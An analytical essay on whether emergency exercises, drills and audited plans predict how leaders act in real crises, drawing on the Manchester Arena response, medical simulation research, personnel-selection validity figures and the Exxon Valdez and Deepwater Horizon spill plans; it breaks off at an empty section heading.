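# Whether crisis drills predict how leaders act in real emergencies

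## What drills and audits measure, and what prediction would require

Organisations that may face an emergency usually rehearse for it. Hospitals practise taking in hundreds of casualties at once, power-station staff practise for an accident at the site, and government departments practise working without their computers. These organisations also write and check emergency plans, and sometimes let outsiders judge how ready they are. Some of this is compulsory. NHS England's standards require hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a desktop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years, as Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) note in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*.

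Emergency planners use the resulting reports to find faults to fix. A regulator or board member may also conclude from them that the people in charge would do the right thing in a disaster, even at great personal sacrifice. That conclusion is about people's future choices, which exercises may not measure at all.

### Crises, exercises and audits

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) defines a crisis as a combination of a serious threat to something people depend on, pressure to act at once, and deep uncertainty about what is happening and what would help. In a crisis, someone may still be able to avert the harm, whereas in a disaster it has already happened. One of the paper's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Operators misread a minor fault and made matters worse by applying the correct remedy for a different problem.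 They then did the same again, until someone worked out the real cause just in time.

An exercise is any planned rehearsal of an emergency. The US federal doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), divides exercises into those that people talk through and those that they act out. The best-known talking exercise is the tabletop, in which participants say what they would do. At Exercise Elsa, a tabletop held on 22 March 2017 in Manchester, 108 health workers, mainly tactical and strategic commanders, discussed how to handle about 400 imaginary casualties from two simultaneous incidents.

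In an operations-based exercise, people carry out their tasks, usually in real time. The smallest type is the drill, which practises one function. *Developing and Delivering Exercises* (Gunns and Leigh, 2016), written for the UK's Emergency Planning College, gives evacuating a building and testing a call-out system as examples. A functional or command-post exercise puts managers in their control rooms and presents them with a developing emergency, while the movement of people and vehicles stays mostly imaginary. Exercise Socrates, held in Manchester, combined a command-post exercise with a drill. Ambulance staff had to distribute 187 simulated casualties of a bombing and gun attack among hospitals, which practised triage as the patient details came in. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies actually deploy, as when fire engines, ambulances and police go to a mock plane crash.

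Carrying out a task during a drill reveals problems that talking about it does not. Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) reviewed 22 published mass-casualty simulations in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*. They relay a warning that staff who only pretend to fetch a cupboard key, or to turn on the water for a decontamination tent, may find in a real emergency that they do not know where the key is or how the water works.

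Plan validation checks that an emergency plan is complete and workable, either by reading it critically or by exercising it. The Socrates exercise also served this purpose, because health planners in Greater Manchester were still developing their scheme for distributing casualties and wanted to test it. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says that no plan in British civil emergency planning should be considered reliable until it has been exercised and shown to work.

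A preparedness audit is an outside body's assessment of how ready an organisation is. The UK government's *Government Cyber Security Policy*, for example, points departments to a Cyber Assessment Framework with separate entries for the response plan and for testing and exercising. Checking a department against those entries would count as a preparedness audit only if an outside assessor did it. Scotland's regional resilience partnerships do something closer to self-assessment. Under Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2018), they assess their own preparedness and use the results to choose what to exercise next. An auditor can establish fairly easily that a plan exists and that the exercises took place on schedule, but would need to make several further inferences to predict how the chief executive will behave in an emergency.

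### What counts as leadership behaviour

Leadership behaviour here means what the people with final authority notice, decide, halt, disclose and account for in a crisis. *Leadership in Times of Crisis* (Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk, 2013) provides the fullest checklist, with ten leadership tasks and a question about each for an imaginary committee of inquiry to ask. The committee is to disregard how the crisis turned out, because the outcome also depends on the speed of the threat, other people's behaviour and the resources available. A leader can therefore perform well in a crisis that ends badly, or be seen as a hero after doing little. Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk observe that Rudy Giuliani and George W. Bush both gained in standing after the attacks of September 2001, though it was not clear what either had done to earn it.

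Six of the ten tasks, and part of a seventh, bear directly on noticing, deciding, halting, disclosing and accounting:

| What leaders do | Tasks in the framework | What the committee asks, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Early recognition; sensemaking | Did leaders make it easy to spot a threat early, and had they rehearsed a way of working out what was going on? |
| Decide | Making critical decisions | Did they think about which decisions were theirs to make, and follow some due process in making them? |
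| Halt | Decoupling (half of "coupling and decoupling") | Did they watch the critical systems and the links between them, with expert help? |
| Disclose | Meaning making; communication | Did they explain the crisis clearly and see that the public got correct information in time? |
| Account | Rendering accountability | Did they give an open account of what they did and failed to do, before and during the crisis? |

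The other tasks are coordinating organisations, learning, and building resilience beforehand. The question for resilience is whether leaders took an active part in crisis preparations, and a leader can meet that standard by attending exercises and working at them. This participation is valuable, but it does not establish how the leader will act in a crisis.

Operational staff treat the injured, isolate the server and answer the telephones. Their work is not always clearly separate from that of leaders. Boin and colleagues note that strategic decisions "do not come with labels", and that leaders are tempted to meddle in operational ones because there are so many more of them. Kuipers (2022), in *Crisis management in government*, adds that people at local level often take the pivotal decisions themselves. But some choices require exceptional authority, such as using lethal force, deploying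 the military or restricting civil liberties. Decisions that protect others but do real harm to the organisation or its leader, such as halting work or disclosing a failure, tend to require such authority too, and a duty engineer can seldom enforce them without support from senior leaders.

Exercises often leave out the top leader's decision. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), a set of annexes to its guidance, contains a model tabletop exercise in which an organisation loses its computer systems to a suspected cyberattack. The organisers' script includes a highly disruptive precaution, an order for every user to log off and shut down, which participants must then respond to. This is sensible design for an exercise aimed at middle managers, but even a flawless performance by them would not show whether the organisation's real head would give such an order. Gunns and Leigh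 describe a much larger exercise, built around an incident at an English nuclear power station, with live activity at the site and local commanders in their control rooms. In that exercise, the controllers played the part of COBR, the national crisis centre where ministers meet.

When senior people do take part, planners simplify the problem for them. The Cabinet Office advises giving them only the detail they need to decide. A leader in a real crisis has to find that detail first, and much of what they find will be wrong.

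### Training, fault-finding and prediction

"Exercises work" can mean that they train people, find faults or predict conduct. Official guidance is mostly about the first two. UK government guidance on business continuity lists three purposes for an exercise: validating arrangements, training staff and testing that procedures and systems function. It does not list forecasting what leaders will choose. The Cabinet Office says that exercising "is not about predicting the future in an exact way", and its template report for organisers states that the exercise did not assess anyone's competence. Yet the same guidance warns that participants who find a scenario unrealistic may respond in ways that do not closely represent their behaviour in a real situation. This implies that their responses to a realistic scenario would represent it, which is a modest claim to prediction.

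An exercise can train people, find faults in a plan or predict how leaders will act without doing the other two. Suppose a hospital drills an evacuation route that everyone already knows to be sound. Staff get faster at it, but the drill finds no fault and gives no evidence of what the hospital's director would do under pressure. Now suppose a call-out test shows that a third of the telephone numbers on the list no longer work. The test has found a serious fault that someone can fix within days, but nobody has acquired a skill, and the result gives no evidence of how the director would act. Or suppose an organisation privately asks each of its directors whether they would stop production on an ambiguous safety warning, then seals the answers and gives no feedback. If those answers matched what the directors did years later, the exercise would have predicted their conduct without teaching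 anything or exposing any flaw in the plan.

Training can even make exercise results less useful for prediction. The director who does worst in an exercise may learn the most from it, and if the debriefing works, a poor result in March is little help in predicting conduct in November. Recommended ways of running exercises can also make prediction harder. Gunns and Leigh want organisers to train people before exercising the plan, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a failure came from the people or from the plan. They also insist on "no fault" learning, in which participants try out responses without fear of seeming to fail, and HSEEP has the same rule for tabletops. These practices help people learn, but a participant who feels free to experiment may pick an option that he would never risk at work, which would mislead an observer trying to forecast his conduct.

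The three claims also need different evidence. Training can be tested by comparing people who took part in an exercise with people who did not, as Skryabina and colleagues did with staff who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, two months after Elsa and Socrates. Fault-finding can be tested by comparing the faults that turn up in exercises with those that turn up in real events. Ledbury and colleagues report that the two overlap, but nine of their 22 papers reported no action to fix anything, so faults found in exercises may not be fixed. Testing prediction requires following people who did well in an exercise and people who did badly into a real crisis, then comparing how they act. Showing that participants do better than non-participants is not enough, because an exercise could improve everyone equally and still not show who would act well.

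### Predictive validity, with an invented example

Predictive validity is how closely test results match later conduct in the situation the test represents. To measure it for leaders, researchers would need to record exercise results before any crisis, wait for real crises, and then have judges score the leaders' conduct without knowing the earlier results. The sample would have to include leaders who did badly in the exercise, whom organisations may have retrained or replaced before a crisis occurs. Most importantly, researchers would need enough crises to study. Skryabina and colleagues attribute the thin evidence on whether exercises help at all to the rarity and unpredictability of mass-casualty incidents, and Ledbury and colleagues call the benefit in real situations "almost impossible to quantify". Predicting individual leaders' choices is even harder because each crisis may provide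 only one or two people to score.

The useful number for a single result is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that result occurs among people who would act well than among people who would not. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. The example below uses invented figures to show how much the ratio matters.

Suppose that 60 of 100 leaders would make a costly decision in a real crisis, such as shutting down a profitable plant, and 40 would not. All of them go through a scheduled drill in which the right answer is to order the shutdown. In the first group 95% pass, but 80% of the second group also pass, because the expected answer is obvious and giving it has no real consequences. The same leaders then take a harder test, which 80% of the first group and 30% of the second pass.

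| Result | Would make the decision (60) | Would not (40) | Total | Chance that a leader with this result would make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the scheduled drill | 57 | 32 | 89 | 64% |
| Fail the scheduled drill | 3 | 8 | 11 | 27% |
| Pass the harder test | 48 | 12 | 60 | 80% |
| Fail the harder test | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |

Before any test, the chance that a given leader would make the decision is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the pass. For the scheduled drill, that ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, which raises the chance only to 64%, so a pass adds little to a forecast. For the harder test, the ratio is 80 divided by 30, or about 2.67, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

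A fail in the easy drill is quite informative, since it cuts the chance from 60% to 27%, but only 11 leaders in 100 fail. A pass is less informative, even when an organisation reports a clean record of them.

Passing five scheduled drills would raise the chance that a leader would act well from 60% to 78%, still just short of the result from one pass on the harder test, even if each drill supplied new evidence. If a leader passes every time because the answer is always obvious, the later passes add little to the first. The harder test also fails 12 leaders who would have acted well, and what a pass implies depends on how many leaders would act well to begin with. If only 20% were willing to make the decision, passing the harder test would raise the chance to just 40%. The example also assumes that each leader either would or would not act, but real people may well halt one project and continue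 another.

Much of the disagreement about exercises concerns the size of this ratio for real leaders. Some people think exercises predict how leaders will act, which would put the ratio well above 1. Others regard plans and exercises as mostly symbolic. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls the extreme case a "fantasy document", a plan that signals control over a disaster nobody knows how to control. A third view is that exercises reveal real faults but don't predict leaders' choices. The dispute involves three questions. The first is whether conduct in an announced exercise carries over to an unexpected emergency. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, when people know they are being tested, from typical day-to-day performance. The second is whether leaders choose differently when the consequences are real. The third is whether good marks from an outside assessor go with good performance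 later.

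## The view that exercises show how an organisation will respond

People who treat exercises as forecasts reason that staff under pressure fall back on what they have practised. One hospital worker told Skryabina and colleagues about responding to the Manchester Arena bombing. The worker panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the action card for the role and "fell into training mode", switching on the control room's computers, phones and television news almost automatically.

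Supporters can also borrow an argument from the psychology of hiring, which distinguishes samples of someone's work, such as a typing test, from signs of character that only suggest how they will work, such as answers to a personality questionnaire. On this view, a realistic exercise is a work sample for a whole organisation. In a hospital's case, it shows whether staff on the wards answer their phones, whether the blood bank can keep up and whether ambulances take the right patients to the right hospital. These things also determine how a hospital copes with a real bombing, and they depend more on arrangements that change little from month to month than on anyone's courage.

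Supporters also have a decent answer to the objection that training changes people after the exercise. If staff do roughly what they rehearsed when the emergency comes, the rehearsed plan predicts their response, and it hardly matters who did badly in the exercise. McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues (2018) hold a confident version of this view about medicine, arguing in *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes* that, under the right conditions, results achieved in training carry over to patient care and then to public health.

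### What happened in Manchester

Health staff in Manchester completed Exercise Socrates less than eight weeks before the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017. The suicide bomber killed 22 people in the arena's foyer as a crowd of 14,000, many of them children and teenagers, was leaving. Another 116 people needed hospital treatment. The exercise scenario had closely resembled the attack, and participants had worked with the draft plan that the health service used that night.

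That plan fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. During the exercises, the hospitals found they could manage their allotted numbers for the first two hours, which gave the health service enough confidence to use the plan in May. One interviewee recalled that ambulance control did not have to ring round asking each hospital whether it could take ten patients.

Others described changes they had made themselves. One had learned from the Socrates exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and was sure that this had changed which patients they chose for theatre that night. Another hospital moved patients through in one direction, as it had in the exercise, and treated injured parents and children together. Blood transfusion staff had already fixed some basic problems that the exercise exposed.

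Skryabina and colleagues collected these accounts in telephone interviews with 21 responders, 13 of whom had attended at least one of the exercises. They also ran an anonymous online survey between August and December 2017. Of the 86 people who answered it, 79 had responded to the Arena bombing and the rest to that year's two London attacks. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The table shows the average ratings of these two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

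| What respondents rated | Exercised (36) | Not exercised (50) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their team's training | 3.36 | 3.16 | 0.232 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Their organisation's command, control and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
| Communication inside the organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.480 |
| Communication with outsiders | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |

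Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their own training more highly than other staff did, but they did not rate their response, or their organisation's command, noticeably higher. Most staff in both groups were clear about their main role (92% and 90%). Of those who answered a question about the major incident plan, 79% in each group said they had followed it.

Survey respondents who had attended an exercise also reported whether it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This gap makes it harder to draw conclusions about leaders, because Elsa's participants were mainly commanders. Elsa was also a tabletop exercise, so its low figure may reflect the format more than the participants, and 13 respondents are too few to tell which explanation is right.

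### How strong the Manchester evidence is

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" that exercises enhanced the response. The evidence is useful but not objective, because staff rated themselves and their own organisations, between about three and seven months after the attack, knowing whether they had been to an exercise. Nobody compared what staff who had and hadn't been to an exercise did for their patients, or how those patients fared. Interviewees who say that a change saved lives may well be right, but the study cannot confirm this.

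Unsurprisingly, people who had recently received extra training rated their training more highly. This was the only significant result among 18 comparisons of this kind. With that many comparisons, about one would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance, but the p-value here was 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The exercises probably did leave staff feeling better prepared, though this doesn't show that they responded better.

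The survey could easily have missed a real benefit. The groups were so small that the ratings are consistent with exercised staff having responded anywhere from slightly worse to nearly half a point better on average than unexercised staff. Unexercised staff also worked beside exercised colleagues and copied them. One interviewee recalled other consultants saying, in effect, that they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If Socrates helped people who never attended it, comparing them with people who did would understate its value.

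Other weaknesses probably bias the results in the exercises' favour. Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who felt that an exercise had helped might have been more likely to respond. Three of the five authors worked in Public Health England's Emergency Response Department when the exercises took place, although not on the teams that delivered them.

The survey's evidence is weakest on leadership. Of the 36 respondents who had been to an exercise, only one had a strategic role in the response, and that person also had a tactical role. Four respondents who had not been to an exercise had strategic roles. Comparing one leader with four cannot show much, whatever statistical method is used. The survey also went only to health organisations, so it did not cover the police and fire commanders whom the public inquiry later criticised.

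Even for teams, Manchester was an unusually favourable case, because the real attack resembled a recent exercise and called for the same plan. That fits the theory that performance on a close sample of a task predicts performance on the task itself. It also makes the result hard to extend to an organisation that rehearsed a flood two years ago and now faces a cyberattack. The worker who fell into training mode wondered whether the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

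### From simulated patients to real ones

Medical researchers can test the view more rigorously than disaster researchers, because hospital teams deal with cardiac arrests and serious injuries all the time. Boet, Bould and colleagues (2014), in *Transfer of learning and patient outcome in simulated crisis resource management*, looked for studies that trained health workers in simulated crises and then measured their behaviour at work or the results for patients. The training covered leadership, communication and decision-making, so it was closer to a commander's job than practising how to insert a tube. They excluded studies that relied only on self-assessment, as the Manchester study did, on the grounds that health professionals judge their own performance inaccurately.

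Nine of more than 5,000 articles qualified. Six measured how people behaved with real patients, and five of those found a significant improvement. In one, researchers randomly assigned 18 surgical trainees to practise on a simulator or discuss similar scenarios in class. The simulator group later scored about 9% higher on behavioural skills when treating real trauma patients, but its technical skills were no better. The sixth study, a trial with only four emergency teams, found an improvement that fell just short of significance.

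The gains did not always last. One hospital ran simulations in its own emergency department, and observers then rated teamwork in 39 real trauma cases. Scores rose on 12 of 14 measures while the simulations continued, then fell to their starting level after the programme ended. In another study, trainee anaesthetists still had their advantage when retested later.

Results for patients are harder to interpret. After simulation training, one trauma centre cut the average time from arrival to a CT scan from 26.4 to 22.1 minutes, but survival did not change significantly. Only one of the nine studies found a clear effect on deaths. A children's hospital introduced regular mock resuscitations, and survival after cardiac arrest rose from 33% to 50% within a year. The study had no comparison group, so some other improvement at the hospital could explain the rise. Boet and colleagues judged the nine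 studies to be at intermediate or high risk of bias overall. Results are less encouraging still for teams that mix several professions. Of 12 studies of such teams that Fung and colleagues reviewed, one found significantly better team behaviour at work and two found lasting reductions in harm to patients.

A much larger meta-analysis, *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education*, found that simulation training had a smaller effect on patients than on trainees' knowledge. The average difference between trained and untrained groups was 1.20 standard deviations for knowledge, about 0.8 for behaviour with real patients and 0.50 for patient outcomes. These figures come from different studies, so they do not follow one group of trainees throughout. Half a standard deviation is still a worthwhile gain, but anyone judging the training by test scores would expect more than twice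 as much.

The evidence above is about training, but researchers have also tested prediction. In 33 studies, they compared the simulation scores of 1,203 clinicians and students with measures of their real work. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they are perfectly related. The pooled correlation between simulation scores and clinicians' behaviour was 0.51, which is high for a test of people. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.24, with a margin of error that included zero.

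These are the best figures for the view that simulated performance predicts real performance. They come mostly from doctors in training, and they support using simulation to assess certain procedural skills. A trainee who inserts a line clumsily into a mannequin will probably be clumsy with a patient too, because the skill is the same and the trainee has no reason to do it differently. An executive deciding whether to shut a plant may have several reasons to act differently in a real emergency than in a drill.

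### Work samples and assessment centres

Employers have collected more data than emergency planners on whether performance in a simulation predicts performance in the real situation. In a work sample test, an applicant does part of the job while someone scores the work. The assessment centre is the closest equivalent in ordinary employment to a command-post exercise. Trained assessors watch candidates, often for management posts, carry out simulated tasks such as meetings, role-plays and dealing with a pile of urgent correspondence.

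For years psychologists overestimated how well both predict job performance. One source of error, across hiring tests generally, was the correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, researchers can compare those people only with one another, and the correlation between scores and performance comes out too low. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that the right correction depends on how the firm hired. If it hired the top half of applicants on the test itself, researchers should raise the observed correlation by 67%. If it hired on something else, the correction should generally be below 10%. Researchers had been applying the large correction to every study, although about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the firm had usually chosen by some other method.

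The revised estimates drop that correction where it did not belong and, for some tests, use newer data. The figure for work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and the figure for assessment centres fell from 0.37 to 0.29. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updates the assessment centre figure to 0.33. Other psychologists have criticised the revision, which leaves most of the estimates uncorrected for range restriction, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

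A correlation of 0.33 means that the test accounts for about 11% of the differences in performance between people. The next table shows what this means in practice. It counts the top half of test scores as a pass and the top half of job performance as doing well, and assumes that both follow a bell curve. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a pass.

| Test and what it predicts | Correlation | Chance that someone who passes does well | Likelihood ratio |
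|---|---|---|---|
| Medical simulation, behaviour with patients | 0.51 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Structured interview, job performance | 0.42 | 64% | 1.8 |
| Work sample or assessment centre, job performance | 0.33 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Medical simulation, patients' outcomes | 0.24 | 58% | 1.4 |

A pass on a work sample raises the chance by 11 percentage points from the 50% it would be without any test. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 is between those of the invented scheduled drill (1.2) and the invented harder test (2.67). A ratio of 1.5 is very useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it is weak evidence for a regulator who needs to know what one particular chief executive will do.

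The figures support the argument from samples. Sackett and colleagues find that tests built around a specific job generally predict job performance better than tests of general traits such as ability and personality. Conscientiousness, for instance, has a validity of only 0.21 when measured with a general personality test. The validity of work samples is fairly stable across settings and should exceed 0.21 in about nine out of ten.

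Structured interviews, however, rank highest, and many of them ask candidates to describe what they did in a past situation. A board that wants to know how its chief executive will behave in a crisis might learn as much from careful questions about hard decisions the executive has already made as from watching an exercise. That is an extrapolation from ordinary jobs. Applying the work-sample figures to crises is one too, because work samples predict overall job performance, and a manager may earn excellent ratings for ten years without having to make a hard decision.

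### The state of the evidence in 2026

Research on disaster exercises lags behind research on medical simulation. In *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, Baxter, Ahmed and Lee (2026) found 17 studies of exercises and training for emergencies with many injured children, all of which reported some improvement. Staff at one hospital got better at the critical first steps over 26 weeks of "disaster huddles" lasting about seven minutes each. Elsewhere, staff put on protective equipment much more completely three months after a course than before it.

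But about 88% of the studies were at high or very high risk of bias, most often because the researchers had not allowed for differences in staff's earlier training and experience. In one, only 14 of 42 participants came back for the follow-up quiz. Baxter and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support definitive recommendations, even about how to train people. The studies also cannot show whether performance in a drill predicts performance in a real mass-casualty incident, because none of the 17 followed its participants into one. They measured success with quizzes, questionnaires and further simulations. One looked at real patients, but only to see how a drill affected their waiting times.

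Evidence on medical simulation in general has grown since 2014, but it has much the same weakness. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, published in 2026, describes the evidence on deaths and serious harm as limited by small samples, single-hospital studies and short follow-up.

In *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* (2025), Katz-Dana, Shiri and colleagues report on a training programme they ran at a 65-bed hospital in southern Israel. The programme shows why better evidence is hard to get. In October 2023, with war under way and the local population suddenly doubled, the hospital had good reason to expect casualties and no time for a controlled trial. Eighty doctors and nurses trained intensively, while senior managers observed the simulations and joined the debriefings. The health ministry ran one large drill before the programme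 and another after it, and its evaluators saw major improvement. This may well have been the best check available, but it used one exercise to confirm the results of another, which cannot show that either resembles a real emergency.

### Teams and the people in charge

Some exercises do require senior people to make decisions. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes 12 tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza, held between 2006 and 2008 in Asia, the Middle East and East Africa. Senior officials from health and other ministries had to make concrete decisions at each stage before the scenario moved on. After pandemic influenza arrived in 2009, countries that had taken part in the joint exercises reported that these had improved their response.

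This was a rare chance to test whether exercises predict how people with real authority act. Researchers could have compared each official's decisions in the exercise with their decisions in 2009, including any that had political or economic downsides. Dausey and Moore provide only the countries' favourable reports about themselves, not this comparison. Better relations between ministries could explain those reports, since participants valued the exercises partly for building such relations.

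The Manchester interviews describe one relevant decision, which was whether to rely on an unfinished plan when casualties were already on the way. An interviewee believed that nobody would have done so without the results of Socrates. If that is correct, an exercise changed a command decision in a real crisis, which is more than sceptics usually concede. But the exercise had made relying on the plan the easier choice as well as the better one, so the case does not show how the same people would have acted if they had had to abandon a failing plan publicly, or admit afterwards that their own mistake had caused deaths.

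This view is reasonably well supported for teams. A hospital that has recently rehearsed its response to a bombing, with the staff and plan it would use in a real one, will probably handle real casualties in much the same way, and better than if it had never practised. The exercise becomes a less reliable guide as months pass and as the real event differs more from the scenario. Supporters of this view have yet to show that leaders' choices in an exercise match their choices in a real crisis when the right choice requires a personal sacrifice.

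## The view that plans and drills are mostly symbolic

A real attack tested Manchester's casualty plan less than two months after health staff had exercised it. Most plans for very large disasters are not tested by a real event for decades, and many never are. Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), argues that organisations use these plans mainly to convince people that dangerous systems are safe and that experts have them under control. He came up with his term for them, "fantasy documents", in 1989 while describing Valdez, a port town that had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

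### Clarke's argument

The argument starts with the pressure on organisations to appear in control. A company that wants to run a nuclear plant must tell regulators, courts and neighbours what it would do in a meltdown, and it can't easily admit that nobody knows. In a 2001 review of Clarke's book, Guillén stresses that Clarke attributes the plans to conflicts among companies, public agencies, local governments, protest groups and the press, not to scheming executives. A company may not even want the plan it ends up writing.

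The second premise is that rare disasters give planners almost no feedback. Power companies repair storm damage every year and learn which of their methods work. They rarely deal with a reactor accident, so they base their plans for one on their storm plans, which makes an unfamiliar danger look like a familiar one. Guillén's favourite example is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which covered lines of command, replacements for dead managers and means of transport. Members of Congress questioned the plan in the early 1980s, asking who would be left to write or read letters.

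When no disaster has tested a plan, people judge it by how it looks. They can see whether it is long and confident and whether it names everyone responsible, but not whether it would work. Allan McConnell and Lynn Drennan, in *Mission Impossible?* (2006), help to explain why organisations often do little more than write a plan. Serious preparation takes money and attention away from daily services for a crisis that may never come, and writing a document takes much less of both.

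If this is right, a plan's approval is weak evidence of how the organisation would act. Leaders cannot carry out an impossible plan, so they will have to improvise, and nobody can tell from the plan how well they would do it. This last inference goes somewhat beyond Clarke, who is mainly concerned with whether organisations can keep the promises in their plans.

His argument is also about documents and does not automatically extend to drills. A drill staged to impress a visiting inspector may have the same weakness as a fantasy document. But a drill in which a crew has to get floating barriers around a ship within five hours provides feedback even if real spills are rare.

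### The Alyeska plan and the Exxon Valdez

Seven oil companies owned the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and had promised to respond first to any spill in Prince William Sound. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* examines the company's 1987 spill response plan. Perhaps two-thirds of its 248 pages were maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted that the plan cover a 200,000-barrel spill. Alyeska objected, then gave the scenario about two pages of detail and described such a spill as "highly unlikely". Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation approved the plan.

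On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in the sound. The table compares the large scenario with what followed.

| | Alyeska's scenario | The Exxon Valdez spill |
|---|---|---|
| Oil lost | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, seas under 5 feet | Calm at first, then 70 mph winds by the third day |
| First response | Booms (floating barriers) and skimmers on site within 2.5 to 5 hours | Full emergency crew on site after at least 14 hours |
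| Communication | Flawless, with every agency coordinated | Confusion over who was in charge |
| Result | 65% of the oil recovered from sea and shore, 5% left behind | Almost 1,100 miles of shoreline oiled within two weeks |

The planners had assumed lighter winds for this scenario than for a spill one-fiftieth of the size. They also made no allowance for ordinary bad luck. Alyeska's only barge for carrying boom was due for replacement, and its boom was ashore, so the barge was delayed ten hours for reloading. A state official radioed from the tanker to wake Alyeska's president, who allegedly didn't believe the news and went back to sleep.

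Some people in Alaska thought the plan was basically sound and that the responders had failed to carry it out. The water stayed calm for two days, but nobody would make an important decision without permission. One official compared this to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive to ask what to do. Clarke doubts that acting more decisively would have helped much. Alyeska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant (chemicals that break up an oil slick) and needed nearly 500,000, and he thinks the slick was too big for any amount of boom (floating barrier) to contain.

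Both explanations may be partly right, and both are reasons not to rely on the regulators' approval of the plan. Regulators had accepted a plan that lacked the necessary supplies, and they could not tell from reading it whether managers would act on their own authority.

They do not seem to have been dishonest. Clarke attributes the failure to a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of filtering out bad news and dwelling on good news, such as the 12 years without a catastrophic spill since the pipeline opened. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who heard about the grounding said it was impossible, because "we have the perfect system". Alyeska had once employed a team that worked only on spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the work to people who mainly had other duties. The head of the state's environment department later admitted that regulators had trusted the industry too much. Their approval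 therefore added little to the company's own assurances.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The federal Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's spill response plan for the region. The plan listed walruses among the animals at risk, although none live in the Gulf. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, it also claimed that BP's contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about eight times what government scientists later estimated the well was releasing. During the spill, skimmers collected about 3% of the oil.

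While the well was still leaking, Clarke wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that planners in Alaska had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to a huge spill. He thought BP had probably made a similar assumption, that shallow-water methods would work in deep water, but said he did not yet have the details. He also pointed out that no response to an open-water spill had ever recovered even 20% of the oil.

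One of Clarke's examples raises a difficulty for his theory. In 1979 another well in the Gulf had blown out and leaked for nearly ten months after the same type of safety device failed. Oil companies and regulators could therefore have used some feedback from a similar accident to write a better plan. In this case the second premise is weaker than Clarke suggests, and his argument depends more on the third, because nobody needed that experience to get a plan approved.

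The commission also found that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had submitted plans almost identical to BP's. This is a bigger problem for forecasting conduct than the mention of walruses in BP's plan, because a regulator cannot use five nearly identical plans to tell which companies would respond well.

### Why failures alone cannot settle the question

Alyeska and BP are well known because their plans failed. Clarke says he studies failures because people usually learn more from criticism than from praise. Studying failures is a good way to find out how plans go wrong, but it cannot show how often approved plans fail, or whether organisations with approved plans do better than others.

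Suppose that 50 of 100 companies would respond well to a disaster and the other 50 badly. A lenient regulator approves nearly every plan, while a strict one rejects the plans of most companies that would respond badly.

| Regulator | Approves, of the 50 that would respond well | Approves, of the 50 that would respond badly | Chance that an approved company responds well | Likelihood ratio of approval |
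|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 48 | 45 | 52% | 1.07 |
| Strict | 48 | 10 | 83% | 4.8 |

A researcher who looked only at bad responses would find approved plans under both the strict regulator and the lenient one, and could use them to criticize either. But the strict regulator's approval is valuable evidence, while the lenient one's is almost worthless. To tell them apart, the researcher would also need to know how often companies that responded well had approved plans.

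Nobody has that count for oil spills, but both approvals suggest that the regulators were lenient. Alaska's officials accepted a plan that assumed fair weather and perfect communications during its worst spill, and the federal regulator accepted a recovery capacity unrelated to what skimmers could do at sea. Regulators are unlikely to catch companies that can't keep their promises if they don't check whether those promises are feasible.

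Some preparation for unfamiliar threats succeeds. *Preparing for the Future* (Boin and Lagadec, 2000) describes the "quite unexpected success" of preparations for the millennium bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000. This is only a partial counterexample, because organisations knew the date of the threat and could test their computers beforehand, which nobody can do with a meltdown. According to Guillén, Clarke's own book also includes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

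### Symbols during and after a crisis

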